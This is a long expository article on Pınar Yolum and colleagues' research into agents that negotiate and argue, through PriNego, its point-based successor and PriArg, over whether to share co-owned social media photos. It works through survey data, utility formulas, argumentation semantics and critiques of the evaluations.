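# Pınar Yolum on agents that negotiate and argue over shared private content

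## Disputes over shared photos and the idea of an agent for each person

The person who posts a group photo on a social network chooses who can see it. The other people in the photo have no say in this, even if it shows them drunk or with people they would rather not be seen with. They can ask the uploader to take it down or complain to the network, but by then others have seen it. Such a photo is co-owned content, meaning content that concerns several people, whoever uploads it. A disagreement among those people about whether, how or with whom to share it is a multi-party privacy conflict.

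Pınar Yolum, Professor of Trustworthy AI at Utrecht University, has worked with various colleagues on one way to settle these conflicts. Each person has an agent, a program that acts only for that user, using their privacy rules. The agents exchange messages and try to agree on a post before it goes online.

### Why agree before posting

Friends already settle some of these conflicts themselves, agreeing by e-mail, text message or phone on who can see a photo, because the social network applies only the uploader's preferences (Such and Criado, 2015, *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*). That takes time, and the average Facebook user then had more than 140 friends and uploaded more than 22 photos.

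Uploaders usually don't ask co-owners before sharing a photo. For *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, Such, Porter and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,033 people in the United States about the last photo that had caused them a conflict; 496 answered as uploaders and 537 as co-owners. Of the co-owners, 96% said that nobody had approached them beforehand. About 90% of the uploaders said they had not asked, and about a third of all uploaders wished they had. It is also not always clear whom to ask, since 23% of the complaints that uploaders described came from someone who was not in the picture. One man, for example, objected to a photo taken through the windshield of his car because the glass was cracked and he thought it made him look bad.

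More than half of the co-owners never complained, and a third of those who kept quiet did so to avoid upsetting anyone. The response was usually crude, since in about three quarters of all cases either the photo came down or nobody did anything. Removal always settled the conflict, but doing nothing left it unsettled in roughly 70% of cases. Only 31 people reported that the uploader had swapped the photo for another, cropped it or blurred a face, and all 31 considered the matter closed. Most conflicts were mild, with about 70% of each group rating theirs 1 or 2 on a five-point severity scale. The figures on asking beforehand cover only photos that had caused conflict, so they do not show how often posting without asking leads to one. Over the previous two months, 47% of the co-owners had never been unhappy about a photo of them that someone else shared, and only 3% had been unhappy five times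 or more.

Kökciyan, Yaglikci and Yolum (2016), in *An Argumentation Approach for Resolving Privacy Disputes in Online Social Networks*, call a complaint after publication "too late". Their case for agreeing beforehand also depends on the premise that uploaders mean no harm and would change a post if they knew it bothered a friend. Mester, Kökciyan and Yolum, in *Negotiating Privacy Constraints in Online Social Networks* (2015), make the stronger claim that people often invade a friend's privacy by accident and that many, once told, choose to take the content down.

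The "recent study" that both papers cite for this is a TED talk, *How giant websites design for you (and a billion others, too)* (2014), by Margaret Gould Stewart, then Facebook's director of product design. Stewart's team had noticed that most of the photos users reported as spam or abuse were ordinary party pictures, and that the person complaining was usually in them. As Radiolab reported in *The Trust Engineers* (2015), Facebook could do little itself because its terms of service did not forbid embarrassing photos, so it encouraged the person to message the friend who had posted the picture. At first only 20% did. When Facebook suggested wording that explained how the photo made them feel, 60% did. In a survey, 90% of people said they would want to know if they had upset a friend.

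Those figures are about speaking up and wanting to hear. Stewart gave none for how many uploaders then took a photo down. In the later survey by Such and colleagues, nearly all of the 496 uploaders had received a complaint; 209 removed the photo and 139 did nothing. About half of the co-owners who had complained said that the photo came down. The survey also supports the claim about accidents, because even uploaders who had thought about the others before posting failed to foresee what those people would object to. This is a reason to ask them rather than guess.

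### Yolum and the people behind the systems

Yolum studied trust before turning to privacy. Universiteit Utrecht's entry for *Prof. dr. P. Yolum Birbil* lists a 2003 doctorate in Raleigh, North Carolina, with a thesis on how authority and trust emerge in referral networks, where agents direct one another to others who may be able to help. Yolum then spent years at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, where the main systems were developed, and has held the Utrecht chair since May 2023. Privacy is still a test case for Yolum's broader work on trust. The abstract of a 2025 keynote, *Operationalizing Trust for Human-AI Collaboration*, presents privacy assistants as a way to turn talk of trustworthy AI into working mechanisms.

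Nadin Kökciyan, whose doctorate Yolum supervised, worked on all the Boğaziçi systems. *PriGuard*, by Kökciyan and Yolum, describes the first, which only detects violations. It turns a user's wishes into commitments from the network to that user, then checks whether the network's current state violates any of them. Kökciyan (2015) reports in *Privacy Management in Agent-Based Social Networks* that the check took about four minutes on a real network of 4,093 users and 88,234 relations.

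Detection does not help two users whose wishes conflict, and Kökciyan planned to work on agreement next. In PriNego, agents negotiate over a post. Yavuz Mester was first author of the paper on it. In PriArg, agents argue about the post instead. Nefise Yaglikci wrote a master's thesis on PriArg under Yolum, *Argumentation for Protecting Users' Privacy in Online Social Networks* (2016), and Kökciyan was first author of the journal article. Dilara Keküllüoğlu led the work on PriNego's successor, presented in *Preserving privacy as social responsibility in online social networks* (Keküllüoğlu, Kökciyan and Yolum, 2018).

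### What an agent knows

PriNego and PriArg share most of their foundations. In both, the uploader's agent draws up a post request containing the proposed picture, text, tags and audience, and sends it to each co-owner's agent before anything appears online. To judge the request, an agent consults an ontology, a machine-readable description of people, relationships, content and contexts from which it can draw inferences. All the agents use the same vocabulary, so "friend" has the same meaning for each of them, but each has its own store of facts, and Alice's agent may have no record of who Bob's friends are. The agents have to communicate partly because no single one has enough information to settle the matter alone.

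Inference matters because much of what people want to hide is never stated in a post. Kökciyan sorts violations by who causes them and by whether the post reveals the information directly or lets someone infer it. A landmark in the background can show where a person was, and a tag can reveal that two people are friends. A filter that looked only for forbidden words or names would miss both.

The privacy rules build on the ontology. Each is an if-then statement about which post requests the agent must reject. Mester and colleagues give the example of Bob, who finds party pictures embarrassing and does not want his family to see them. His rule says that if a post request contains a party picture and its audience includes a member of his family, the agent must reject the request, give the audience as the part at fault, and name the family member. Suppose Alice wants to post a party picture with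 Bob in it, and the audience includes Errol. The rule does not mention Errol, but Bob's agent finds in its ontology that Errol belongs to Bob's family, so the rule applies and the agent rejects the request because of him. The part of the request that an agent objects to, here one member of the audience, is called the rejection reason.

The word "party" in that rule is hard to apply because the same picture can have different contexts for the people in it. Mester and colleagues give the example of a businessman who goes to a bar at night and the bartender who serves him. They are in the same place at the same time, but the businessman is probably there to relax and the bartender is working. An agent that inferred the context from the location would get one of them wrong. Each agent therefore works out the context for its own user, so the same photo counts as eating and drinking for the customer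 and as work for the bartender. Carol, who is also in Alice's picture, works as a bartender and has not told Filipo. Bob's agent treats the photo as a party picture, but Carol's agent treats it as a work picture and applies a different rule. Kökciyan and colleagues use the same idea in PriArg, with the example of a classroom photo that shows the student learning and the instructor working.

### Four aims that do not sit easily together

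Mester and colleagues set out four properties that a system for co-owned content should have.

- **Automation:** agents do the work, since people cannot discuss every post that concerns them.
- **Fairness:** the system changes only what is wrong with a post. If the caption is the trouble, the caption goes and the picture stays.
- **Concealment:** a user's privacy rules, which are themselves private, stay hidden from the other agents.
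- **Protection before exposure:** the system finds the problem before anyone has seen the post.

Fairness has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech and mainly protects the uploader, who would lose the whole post if one objection could remove it.

They then compare PriNego with three alternatives. Primma-Viewer is a Facebook application in which co-owners write a sharing policy together. Facebook's own reporting tool lets a user ask for a photo to be removed. FaceBlock blurs faces in pictures taken with Google Glass, a camera worn as spectacles, according to rules that people nearby send to the wearer.

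| System | Automation | Fairness | Concealment | Protection before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriNego | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Primma-Viewer | no | yes | no | yes |
| Facebook reporting | no | no | yes | no |
| FaceBlock | yes | no | no | yes |

The designers assigned the marks themselves, based on how each system works. Nobody asked users how satisfied they were with the outcomes, although the paper defines fairness in the comparison as users' satisfaction with an agreement. Systems marked "yes" on the same criterion also vary a good deal, most of all on concealment.

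The uploader's agent needs to know which part of a post is objectionable in order to change only that part, but every reason for a rejection reveals some information. If Bob's agent wants Errol removed from the audience for a party picture, Alice learns that Bob is keeping something from Errol and can probably guess what. Mester and colleagues limit this by having an agent give one reason at a time, which reveals one consequence of its rule but not the rule itself. PriNego also allows an agent to refuse without giving a reason, which conceals more but doesn't tell the uploader's agent what to change. In PriArg, an agent can also limit what it reveals by giving a vaguer reason, such as "leisure" instead of "festival", though Kökciyan and colleagues note that this may make the result of the argument less accurate.

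Protecting people before a post exposes them can also work against fairness. The post must stay offline while the agents disagree, so a co-owner whose agent never gives way has a veto.

In the survey by Such and colleagues, the most common reason co-owners gave for not complaining about a photo was awkwardness. An agent that objects routinely would spare those people the conversation. But a quarter of the co-owners who stayed silent had not thought the photo worth a complaint. An agent with a strict rule would have objected for them anyway, and the uploader would have lost part of a post over a photo that the co-owner, on seeing it, would have let go.

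### The rules have to be there already

Whether an agent objects in the right places depends on its rules. Mester and colleagues assume that the user's concerns are already in the ontology as rules. Kökciyan and colleagues assume the same, though they acknowledge that people mostly have trouble stating their privacy preferences. They mention that a program might learn the rules from a user's behaviour, but they do not attempt this.

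The argument for PriNego starts from the complaint that users of ordinary privacy settings cannot list all their concerns in advance, yet PriNego also depends on rules that users write in advance. General rules reduce the problem, since Bob can write one about parties and family without foreseeing Alice's photo or naming each relative. But he still has to think of the rule, because his agent accepts any post request that no rule tells it to reject. If Bob has never written a rule about pictures of himself at a protest, his agent will approve such a picture for whatever audience Alice chooses, and Alice's agent will treat that as Bob's consent.

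## Negotiation in PriNego and its successor with points

In PriNego, only the uploader's agent makes proposals, and the co-owners' agents respond to them. Mester and colleagues chose this design partly because posts are hard to compare. A buyer haggling over a price knows which of two offers is better, but it is much less clear which of two posts is more private.

### Alice's party picture in two rounds

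Alice gives her agent the party picture, an audience of Bob, Carol, Errol and Filipo, and a limit of five rounds. She could also supply spare pictures, but she has none. Her agent first decides whom to ask. Mester and colleagues' agent asks everyone tagged in the post, in this case Bob and Carol. A more careful agent might also ask people who are not tagged. For example, a picture of Alice and Bob taken in Charlie's office reveals where Charlie works even though he is not in it.

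Alice's agent sends the post request to both co-owners' agents. Bob's agent rejects it because of his relative Errol. Carol's agent objects to the picture, which shows her at work, and to the audience, which includes Filipo, but it reports only Filipo. An agent can give only one reason per round, so it picks the one that would change the post least. It raises objections to the audience before the text, and to the text before the picture. The limit helps with concealment and also saves effort, because a large change can make other objections irrelevant. If Alice's agent swapped the picture, the new one might show different people, and the agent would have to consult them instead.

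Alice's agent now removes Errol and Filipo from the audience and asks again. Neither co-owner's agent finds a rule that applies, so both accept, and the picture goes online after two rounds. Its audience has shrunk from four people to the two who appear in it.

The agent handles other objections similarly. If someone rejects a caption, the agent deletes it. If someone rejects the picture, the agent searches the uploader's spare pictures for one that avoids all the objections it has collected so far. If a revision leaves the post with no audience or no content, the agent gives up and doesn't publish the post.

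### Why rejection reasons cannot conflict

Alice's agent could satisfy both co-owners' agents because privacy rules in PriNego only forbid things. An agent cannot reject a post for leaving something out. If Carol wanted her sister to see the picture, her agent could not block Alice's post until Alice added the sister. It would have to start a separate negotiation over a post of its own. Every objection to an audience is therefore a request to remove someone, and two removals never contradict each other. A removal also cannot cause a new objection, because the rules apply only to what a post contains. A new picture can cause one, since it brings in new content.

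This guarantee covers only the co-owners' agents. Alice wanted four people to see the picture, which conflicted with what Bob and Carol wanted. Her agent resolved the conflict by giving up everything the others asked for. Mester and colleagues allow for agents that ignore some reasons, but they do not work out how such an agent would decide which to ignore. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues object that an uploader who wanted to reach ten people could end up reaching three.

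The co-owners are at a disadvantage when the rounds run out. The uploader sets the limit, and if the agents reach it before the uploader's agent gives up, the algorithm returns the latest version of the post without asking anyone about it. In one test scenario, Alice wants to post a picture taken on 1 May 2014, but Carol has a rule against any picture from that day. Alice's agent replaces it with a second picture, which also shows Bob, but Bob dislikes how he looks in it. A third picture satisfies everyone. If Alice had set the limit at one round, her agent would have posted the second picture without asking Bob.

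Mester and colleagues tested PriNego with an Android application connected to Facebook, using six test accounts and three scenarios adapted from earlier research. Two of these are described above. In the third, Bob wants to post a beach picture of Alice to an audience that includes David, who has just given her a job, and Alice's agent has him removed. The agents agreed in two or three rounds each time. The designers chose the scenarios and wrote the rules, and no real users took part. The test shows that the program runs as intended on a live network, but not how often agents with real people's rules would agree, or what would be left of the posts.

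### Putting a number on a post

Keküllüoğlu, Kökciyan and Yolum outlined a way to give the uploader's interests some weight in *Strategies for Privacy Negotiation in Online Social Networks* (2016) and tested it in the 2018 paper. Each agent calculates a utility between 0 and 1 for a proposed post and compares it with a threshold its user has chosen. The uploader's agent can now refuse further concessions, and a co-owner's agent can accept a post that breaks some of its rules.

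The uploader loses utility only by losing audience:

*uploader's utility = 1 − (people removed ÷ people in the original audience)*

For the co-owner, each privacy rule has a weight from 1 to 10. The agent multiplies the weight of each broken rule by the number of audience members who break it, and adds up the results:

*co-owner's utility = 1 − (sum of weight × people breaking the rule) ÷ (10 × people breaking any rule in the original post)*

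Suppose Bob wants to share a photo of Alice eating and drinking with an audience of ten. Alice has a rule with weight 6 against showing her leisure pictures to colleagues, and a rule with weight 3 against showing Errol any picture of her. David and Irene are colleagues, so they count for 12 and Errol counts for 3, which makes her utility 1 − (12 + 3)/30 = 0.5. This is below her threshold of 0.8, so her agent rejects the post. Bob's threshold is 0.7.

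Keküllüoğlu and colleagues intend the co-owner's utility to fall as more unwanted people see a post, but the formula does this only while the agents are revising a given post, because its divisor comes from the original audience. If a post breaks a single rule of weight 6, its first utility is 0.4 whether one colleague would see it or fifty. The original audience can also affect who is acceptable later. If Errol had been the only unwanted viewer from the start, Alice's utility would have been 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, and her agent would have objected to him. Because the original audience also included David and Irene, removing them raises her utility to 0.9, and Errol can stay.

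### Three ways to settle Bob's photo

Under the first strategy, Good-Enough-Privacy, the co-owner's agent gives one reason per round, as in PriNego, and starts with the rule that reduces its user's utility most. Alice's agent asks Bob's agent to remove David and Irene. This leaves eight viewers, with a utility of 0.8 for Bob and 0.9 for Alice. Both are above their thresholds, so the photo goes online and Errol sees it.

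Under Maximal-Privacy, Alice's agent gives all its reasons at once and withdraws the least important ones only if Bob's agent refuses. Bob's agent removes David, Irene and Errol, which lowers Bob's utility to exactly 0.7 and raises Alice's to 1. With a threshold of 0.75, Bob's agent would have refused, Alice's agent would have dropped its objection to Errol, and the outcome would have been the same as under Good-Enough-Privacy.

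Both strategies consider each post separately, so one friend could get the worse outcome every time. Reciprocal Privacy keeps an account between each pair of users, who start with five points each. The uploader can give the co-owner points to accept a post. By default, each point given lowers the uploader's utility by 0.1 and raises the co-owner's by the same amount.

For the same photo, Alice's agent first sends Bob's agent a list of the people it objects to, in order of importance. Bob's agent offers the unchanged post with no points. This leaves Alice's agent 0.3 short of its threshold, so it asks for three points. Giving them lowers Bob's utility from 1 to 0.7, which he can still accept. The photo goes online and all ten people see it. Bob now has two points and Alice has eight.

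Even with the points, David, Irene and Errol see what they would have seen if Bob had never asked. Alice can use the points later to get Bob's agent to accept a picture of him that his rules oppose, so she is compensated for losing some privacy by being able to reduce Bob's. This may be a reasonable bargain if the two of them post about each other equally often and mind it about equally. The points are worth little to Alice if she rarely posts, because points pass only from uploader to co-owner and she can use these only with Bob.

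The account does restrain Bob if he keeps posting. Suppose he wants to share a second photo of Alice on the same terms but has only two points left, not the three he needs. If the agents build on Good-Enough-Privacy, his agent removes David and offers the two points. Alice then gets a utility of 0.7 from the post and 0.2 from the points, and her agent accepts. Bob now has no points, and until Alice posts something about him and gives him points for it, he can satisfy her agent only by removing people. If the agents build on Maximal-Privacy instead, his agent removes all three people from the second photo and offers no points.

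Bob can also spend at most three points on any one post without falling below his threshold of 0.7, so he cannot get full exposure of a photo that Alice's agent rates below 0.5. Alice does lose some privacy, however, because Bob's agent receives the names of all three people she wanted to exclude, in order, even though none of them ends up excluded.

### The simulation and its measure

To get realistic rules, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues interviewed ten people they knew, five women and five men. Each looked at five pictures, imagined being in them, and said who should see them. One teacher did not want students or their parents to see beach pictures. Others wanted to hide wedding pictures from people they had not invited. The system could not handle every concern. For example, it could not identify which friends disagreed with a protest that someone had attended.

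The simulation used part of a real Facebook network, with 50 users and 563 relations. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues formed 25 pairs of friends and gave each agent two or three randomly weighted rules modelled on the interviews. They set every threshold at 0.7 and designed each post to break all the co-owner's rules, so every post caused a dispute. For the strategies with points, each pair shared ten posts, 250 in all.

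Keküllüoğlu and colleagues wanted a measure that favoured outcomes in which both users do well and neither does much better than the other. In *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media*, Such and Rovatsos (2014) used the product of the two utilities to choose between outcomes. That product is 0.56 for utilities of 0.7 and 0.8, but also for 1 and 0.56. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues therefore multiplied it by one minus the difference between the utilities and called the result "preserved privacy". The first pair then scores 0.50 and the second 0.31. For the simulation, they also scaled each score against the best that the agents could have achieved in that dispute.

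Before that scaling, the formula gives these scores for Bob's photo. "Uploader overrides" is the usual practice on social networks, where Bob simply posts.

| Outcome | People removed | Bob's utility | Alice's utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader overrides | nobody | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Good-Enough-Privacy | David, Irene | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Maximal-Privacy | David, Irene, Errol | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
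| Reciprocal Privacy, counting points | nobody | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Photo stays offline | everyone | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Without the points, Reciprocal Privacy would score 0.25 here, the same as an override, because the same people see the photo in both cases. It is unclear from the measure's definition whether points count.

On average, Good-Enough-Privacy and Maximal-Privacy did better than letting the uploader override, though by less than Keküllüoğlu and colleagues had expected. They then separated out the pairs in which at least one user was strict, meaning the user wanted most of the audience removed. The override did noticeably better among these pairs, but both strategies did far better than the override among the rest.

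This does not mean that strict users are better off when friends ignore them. If the agents find no version that both sides accept, the photo stays offline and the uploader's utility is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the co-owner's utility. An override gives the uploader a utility of 1, and its score is the square of the co-owner's utility, so it beats a refusal whenever the co-owner's utility is above zero. "Preserved privacy" is a misleading name for this measure, because complete protection gets the lowest score. There is still a case for giving the uploader's wishes some weight, since a measure of privacy alone would favour a system that blocked everything.

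The strategies with points did well among strict pairs. Trading let agents agree on posts that would otherwise have stayed offline. More posts also appeared because, as in PriNego, the uploader's agent shared the latest proposal even if a strict co-owner's agent was still objecting at the end of the last round. Such a post can score above zero, so the scores for strict pairs partly reflect posts that the co-owner never accepted.

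Points worked better when added to Maximal-Privacy than to Good-Enough-Privacy, where some users spent all their points early and later posts stayed offline. Hybrids that first tried to agree without trading, and let agents buy acceptance only if that failed, did better still. In a separate run, one user in each pair appeared in the other's posts but never shared any, and the override did even worse than before. All these results come from programs with fixed thresholds. No person judged whether three points made up for a colleague seeing a photo, and Keküllüoğlu and colleagues suggest a user study as a next step.

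### Agents that know each other's utilities

Such and Rovatsos's agents settle a disagreement in one step, without haggling. Each user has a closeness score for every possible viewer and a cut-off below which people may not see the item. The agents calculate both users' utilities, on a scale up to 10, for each possible outcome, and each agent proposes the outcome with the highest product of the two. In their example, the first user would let two of four people see a photo and the second would let all four, so they disagree about two people. Letting in only the person whom the first user rates just below the cut-off gives utilities of 9 and 7.5, and a product of 67.5. Letting in both gives 60, only the other person 56.25, and neither 50. With the utilities from Bob's photo, the same method would remove David and Irene, as Good-Enough-Privacy does.

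Neither agent can gain by proposing something else. In tests on random data, the less favoured user always kept at least 75% of the maximum utility. The search becomes very slow as the number of disagreements grows. With more than 40 possible viewers, it had not finished after seven days, so Such and Rovatsos developed shortcuts. With 200 viewers, the best shortcut, stopped after half a second, lost less than 3% of the utility it reached with unlimited time.

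The method works only if each agent can calculate the other's utility, which requires knowing the other user's sharing policy and closeness to every viewer. Alice's agent would have to disclose far more than the three names it gives Bob's agent under Reciprocal Privacy. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues keep utilities hidden for this reason, but hiding them makes it harder to find a good bargain. For the second photo, Bob's agent gave two points when one would have been enough. Bob's agent also cannot check whether a demand for points is justified, so an agent that exaggerated the weight of its user's rules could demand more. The simulation did not include such agents.

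An agent could also estimate what other people want without being told. Yolum later explored this with a group led by Emre Erdogan. *Mitigating Privacy Conflicts with Computational Theory of Mind* (Erdogan, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that start from assumptions about other users' preferences and revise them after seeing what those users' agents do.

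## Argument in PriArg

In PriNego, Alice's agent removed Errol from the audience because Bob's agent objected that he was a relative. If Bob's agent had been wrong, Alice's agent would still have removed him, because an agent can accept or ignore a rejection reason but cannot question it. The versions with utilities and points have the same limitation. PriArg lets agents dispute each other's reasons.

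*Argumentation for Resolving Privacy Disputes in Online Social Networks* (Kökciyan, Yaglikci and Yolum, 2016) describes a simple case in which Bob wants to post a photo of Alice, who does not want people to know when she is abroad. Her agent mistakenly assumes that the photo was taken abroad and rejects the post. Bob's agent knows which country Alice was born in, believes the photo was taken there, and argues that she was in her home country. Alice's agent asks Carol's agent for a counter-argument but gets none, so the photo goes online.

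### Assumptions and attacks

PriArg uses assumption-based argumentation, a formal method in which an agent builds arguments from facts, if-then rules and assumptions. Nobody can dispute the facts. An assumption is something the agent takes to be true without proof, and each assumption has a contrary, a statement that would defeat it. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions.

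Kökciyan and colleagues' main example is a photo of Bob with a wristband from Oktoberfest. Alice's agent starts by assuming there is no reason to reject the post. The contrary of this assumption is that Bob rejects it. Bob has a privacy rule against posts that show him at a festival. His agent infers a festival from any object that came from Oktoberfest and is not "ordinary", meaning that people could not easily have got it elsewhere. Bob's agent knows where the wristband came from and assumes that it is not ordinary, so it concludes that Bob rejects the post. This conclusion attacks the assumption made by Alice's agent.

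The dispute can stop there or go on. Kökciyan and colleagues treat each stopping point as a separate scenario.

| Scenario | Latest move | Assumption under attack | Result if the dispute ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice posts without asking | none | shared |
| 2 | Bob's agent: the wristband shows that Bob was at a festival | there is no reason to reject the post | not shared |
| 3 | Alice's agent: a shop called Gifty sells the wristband, so it is ordinary | the wristband is not ordinary | shared |
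| 4 | Bob's agent: Gifty's website is down, so the shop has closed | Gifty sells the wristband | not shared |
| 5 | Alice's agent: Gifty has a second website | Gifty has only one website | shared |

Each new argument flips the result because it defeats the previous argument and so restores the one before that. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, sums up this principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and formalizes it using admissible sets. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. In PriArg, an argument wins if it belongs to at least one admissible set.

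In Scenario 5, Alice's arguments form an admissible set. Bob's festival argument attacks her assumption that the post is acceptable, but her shop argument attacks the festival argument. The shop being closed counts against the shop argument, but her argument from the second website counters that objection. In Scenario 4, Alice's agent cannot counter it, so no admissible set can include the shop argument, and nothing else defends the post.

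Some of these steps are weak. A closed shop may have sold many wristbands before it closed, and the rule that Alice's agent uses in Scenario 5 checks that Gifty has two different web addresses but not that the second one works. The agents cannot raise such objections because they can attack assumptions but not rules. The designers also decide in advance which kinds of statement count as assumptions and what the contrary of each is.

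This could matter in the dispute about the photo taken abroad. Bob's agent treats a person's country of birth as their home country. If Alice had emigrated and was back on a visit, the photo would reveal the absence she wanted to hide, but her agent could not challenge the rule. In the wristband dispute, Alice's agent likewise cannot challenge Bob's wish to keep festivals private, and can only argue that this photo does not fall under his rule.

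### Building the dispute together

No agent has all of this information at the start, so the agents collect it by passing a "case" back and forth. A case contains rules, assumptions, facts, contraries and a status, which is either "ongoing" or "stop". Alice's agent puts in the facts about the post, its assumption that the post is acceptable and the contrary of that assumption. Bob's agent adds the new facts to its ontology, which may lead to further inferences, and looks for rules that would prove the contrary of one of Alice's assumptions. It adds whatever it finds to the case, along with the contrary of each of its own assumptions, which is what Alice's agent would have to prove in reply.

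The agents take turns until one of them has no new attack and sets the status to "stop". Alice's agent then gives the case to a program that works out the winning arguments, and posts the photo if its original assumption is among them. In Yağlıkçı's thesis, an agent had to stop unless it could answer all the assumptions open to attack. The journal article requires an answer to only one, which suits the method better because an argument fails if any of its assumptions fails.

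An agent that lacks a rule or a fact can ask other agents for it. In Scenario 3 Alice's agent has a rule that anything sold in a shop is ordinary, but another agent has to tell it about Gifty. In Scenario 4 Bob's agent has no reply until David's agent provides the rule that a shop is closed if its only website is down, along with the assumptions that Gifty has one website and that this website is down. Each agent chooses whom to consult, and Kökciyan and colleagues suggest asking those likely to know, such as a shop owner rather than a young child.

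They also state a theorem that the algorithm always produces a complete case, provided that the agent consults everyone available for both rules and facts and withholds nothing. A case is complete if it contains every relevant rule, fact, assumption and contrary that the agent could have supplied. Since the algorithm adds everything it finds, the theorem under that proviso is close to a description of the algorithm, and the proof is a short sketch of this point. The theorem does not show that the final decision is good.

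Completeness also conflicts with concealment, because an agent that withholds a rule no longer meets the condition. The compromise is abstraction, which replaces a specific term with a vaguer one, such as "festival" with "leisure". If the replaced term is an assumption, the agent must also choose a contrary for the vague term. Keeping the original contrary lets Alice's agent reply as before, so the result stays accurate, but it may reveal what the vague term was meant to hide. Using the contrary of the vague term hides more but may change the result. The agents in the published tests did not use abstraction.

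### What people thought of the wristband dispute

Kökciyan and colleagues asked two groups whether Alice should share the photo in Scenarios 1 to 4. They interviewed 36 people from the computer engineering department at Boğaziçi University, 33 of them graduate students and 27 of them men. The other 68 people, 50 of them women, answered an online survey advertised on Facebook. Both groups judged the dispute as outsiders.

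| Scenario | PriArg's decision | Interviewees in favour of sharing | Online respondents in favour of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Alice does not ask | share | 83.3% | 64.7% |
| 2: Bob objects | do not share | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 3: Alice mentions the shop | share | 52.8% | 20.6% |
| 4: Bob says it has closed | do not share | 2.8% | 7.4% |

Kökciyan and colleagues conclude that PriArg's decisions are mostly in line with people's expectations and that argumentation is a good way to mimic how people think about privacy. People did respond to the arguments. Among the interviewees, the number in favour of sharing rose from two to 19 when Alice mentioned the shop, and fell to one when Bob said it had closed. Among the online participants, it rose from five to 14 and then fell back to five.

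In three of the four surveyed scenarios, PriArg makes the same decision as a much simpler rule, which is to share the photo unless Bob objects. In Scenario 3, PriArg overrides his objection. The simple rule matches the online majority in all four scenarios, while PriArg matches it in three. PriArg matches the majority of interviewees in all four, but in Scenario 3 that majority was 19 out of 36, and the interviewers had repeatedly told people to be objective and use only the information in the scenario. Neither survey included Scenario 5, the other case in which PriArg overrides Bob.

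Kökciyan and colleagues attribute the online result partly to a general reluctance to share, since 35% of that group opposed sharing even in Scenario 1. But the number of online respondents who opposed sharing rose from 24 in Scenario 1 to 54 in Scenario 3, so at least 30 people who had not objected to the photo at first sided with Bob after hearing about the shop.

People opposed sharing for two main reasons. Some felt that the system should respect Bob's concern unless the argument against it was very strong. Others thought that finding the wristband in a shop was weak evidence. Yağlıkçı reports that eight interviewees noticed that Alice only *thought* the shop sold the wristband, and said they would change their minds if she *knew*. Another eight refused for reasons outside the scenario, for example that Bob's friends might have been at the same event. The published figures include one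 undecided interviewee among those against sharing.

Yağlıkçı treats the outside reasons as a failure to follow instructions. But Bob might want his agent to consider such reasons, since friends who saw him at the festival would recognise the wristband whether or not a shop sold it. In the online version, Alice also says only that one "might" find such a wristband at Gifty. PriArg does not account for this kind of doubt, because it gives an unrefuted assumption as much weight as a fact.

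The dialogue may have influenced people in another way. Bob says he does not want his festival pictures shared, and Alice replies that viewers might not be able to tell where he was. Her reply addresses a worry about what the photo reveals. But the photo is still a festival picture, and the agents' case lists the wristband's origin as a fact throughout, so anyone who took Bob's words literally had no reason to change their mind.

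### Whether a more cautious agent would help

To bring PriArg closer to the online answers, Kökciyan and colleagues suggest that an agent concerned about other people's privacy could use sceptical semantics. An argument would then win only if it belonged to every acceptable set of arguments, not just one.

This matters when two arguments attack each other. Dung gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican and so presumably not. Each conclusion belongs to an admissible set, but a sceptical reasoner accepts neither. If Alice's and Bob's agents simply made opposite assumptions about whether the wristband was ordinary, PriArg as built would share the photo, but a sceptical version would not.

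Scenario 3 has no such standoff. The shop argument attacks the festival argument, the festival argument attacks Alice's original assumption, and nothing attacks the shop argument. Dung's definitions make it possible to check what stricter standards would do:

- The grounded extension begins with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds whatever they defend. It therefore takes in the shop argument and then Alice's original assumption.
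- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow any further. No admissible set can contain the festival argument, because nothing answers the shop argument, so the only preferred extension consists of all Alice's arguments.
- A stable extension attacks every argument outside it, and the set of Alice's arguments does this too.

All three standards let Alice share the photo. They always agree when a dispute is finite and its attacks form no cycle. In Yağlıkçı's comparison for Scenario 4, the grounded, preferred and stable sets are likewise identical.

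The only sceptical version that would behave differently requires an argument to belong to every admissible set. The empty set is always admissible, so no argument could win. Alice's agent would then never post anything it had asked about under the rule in Yağlıkçı's thesis, which requires a winning argument for sharing. It would post everything under the rule in the journal article, which requires only that no rejection wins. Sceptical semantics can therefore reproduce the online majority's answer to Scenario 3 only by disregarding the argument entirely.

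Kökciyan and colleagues also suggest a second repair, letting some arguments count for more than others. They point to three existing methods, which they left for future work. ABA+ extends assumption-based argumentation with a ranking of assumptions and can reverse an attack from a lower-ranked assumption on a higher-ranked one. If "Gifty sells the wristband" ranked below "the wristband is not ordinary", Bob's assumption would defeat Alice's and the photo would stay offline. ASPIC+, a different argumentation framework, can rank rules. Value-based argumentation links each argument to a value, such as privacy, and can disregard attacks on arguments whose values matter more.

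Some form of preference seems necessary, but the right ranking is not obvious. Putting facts above guesses would satisfy the interviewees who objected that Alice did not know about the shop. However, Bob does not know that the wristband is unique either, as one interviewee pointed out in Scenario 2, so both sides are guessing. Keeping the photo offline requires a rule that favours the person who would be exposed. If that rule is too strong, no reply can succeed, and Bob has the same veto as in PriNego.

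### What the agents take on trust and give away

PriArg assumes that agents supply correct facts and rules. Kökciyan and colleagues justify this by saying that the agents are connected in the social network, but the survey evidence on photo conflicts shows that connected people still upset each other. Alice's agent could invent a shop, and it would win the argument unless Bob's agent or someone it consulted knew that the shop did not exist. An honest mistake by David's agent would have the same effect in Bob's favour.

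Every dispute in the worked examples has two sides. If a photo shows several people, the uploader's agent argues with each co-owner's agent separately, and Yağlıkçı's implementation keeps the photo offline if any co-owner's agent still rejects it. PriArg decides only whether to share the post as proposed. Unlike PriNego, it does not shrink the audience or look for another picture.

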